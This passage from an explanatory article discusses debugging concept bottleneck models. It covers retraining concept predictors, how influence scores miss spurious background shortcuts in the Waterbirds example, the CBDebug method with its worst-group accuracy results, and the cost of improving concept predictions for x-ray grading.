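Accuracy on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, was 68.4% with retraining and 64.9% without it. On hospital notes, it was 89.3% with retraining and 85.0% without. Of the components Yu and Zhao removed in turn, retraining made the biggest difference on all eight datasets. But they don't compare their score with other ways of choosing what to retrain, such as picking predictors at random or the least accurate ones, so the gain could come from retraining in general or from the extra examples.

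Choosing the highest scores is provably optimal, but only in the sense that it gives the largest sum of scores. The proof doesn't show how much retraining those predictors will improve accuracy. The predictor of the final answer is also a candidate for retraining, along with the concept predictors, but its score can include errors that no amount of training could remove. Correcting the answer replaces it with the right one and brings the loss to zero, so the score includes every error that remains after the answer's parents are correct.

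### A fault that correct labels can't reveal

All of these scores are used to find concepts that the model predicts wrongly. A model can also predict a concept perfectly and be wrong to use it. For example, a model might always identify the background correctly, but call every bird on water a waterbird and every bird on land a landbird.

| Photographs | Predicted background | Errors before substitution | Errors after substitution |
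|---|---|---|---|
| 45 waterbirds on water | Water | 0 | 0 |
| 5 waterbirds on land | Land | 5 | 5 |
| 45 landbirds on land | Land | 0 | 0 |
| 5 landbirds on water | Water | 5 | 5 |
| **100** | | **10** | **10** |

The background concept causes all ten errors, but its influence is zero on every measure because each background label matches the prediction it replaces. Switching the background between water and land would change all 100 answers.

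Choosing repairs by influence can even make the fault worse. If the encoder also missed the water behind six of the 45 waterbirds, the model would make 16 errors and the background would have an influence of 6. A developer who relied on that number would build a better water detector, although the model shouldn't be using water at all.

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, address this kind of fault with a method called CBDebug. A person first looks through the model's concepts and removes those it shouldn't use, such as "beach". CBDebug then retrains the model in three steps:

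1. Record how strongly each training image activates the removed concepts.
2. Train a classifier to distinguish the real pairings of these activations with class labels from randomly shuffled pairings. Images that look more like the shuffled data, such as a waterbird on grass, get more weight in training.
3. Add pictures of the unwanted concepts to images with low weights, such as a patch of bamboo to a waterbird on water.

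They measured accuracy on the group where each model did worst, since an average can hide failures like the ten misclassified birds. Six graduate students chose which concepts to remove. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, a dataset with the same bias as the example. One model's concepts are image patches, and the other's are words.

| | Image patches | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 25.8% |
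| Concepts removed | 74.4% | 13.9% |
| Concepts removed, then ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 51.9% |

Removing concepts without retraining made the word-based model worse, perhaps because it had learned to rely on them heavily. With ordinary retraining, it came to rely on substitutes. After "forest" and "tree" were removed, for instance, "bamboo" became one of its main concepts for landbirds. CBDebug did better, but its results on the word-based model varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16 points. Step 2 alone had a slightly higher average, 55.6%.

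The method also depends on what the person chooses to remove. When two students reviewed the same word-based Waterbirds model, their choices matched only about half the time.

Whether the result counts as a repair can depend on the measure. In a test on celebrity photographs, the task was to tell blond hair from dark hair, and a language model chose which concepts to remove. Removing them raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%. Influence is based on average error, so by that measure the removal did harm. A developer who suspects a shortcut should measure errors separately for each combination of class and background, or use test data in which the usual correlation doesn't hold.

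### The cost of a better prediction

Even when a model is right to use a concept, the group with the most influence may not be the best one to repair. Influence measures the gain from perfect concept values, but a developer can usually improve the values only somewhat. Suppose spurs have an influence of 12 points and narrowing has 4. With money for 2,000 more labelled x-rays, the developer could remove a tenth of the spur errors or three-quarters of the narrowing errors. If the error in the grade falls in proportion, repairing spurs gains 1.2 points and repairing narrowing gains 3.

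The proportion is uncertain because the concept errors that are easiest to remove may not be the ones that change the grade. A developer can test this by training a stronger encoder for spurs alone and substituting its predictions, instead of the labels, into the existing model. The fall in error shows how much of the influence this encoder can deliver without retraining $f$. Training encoders on a quarter, half and all of the existing data would show whether spur errors are still falling as the data grow. If they have levelled off, and a radiologist who sees only the same x-rays can't find the missed spurs either, the developer needs better images rather than more labels.
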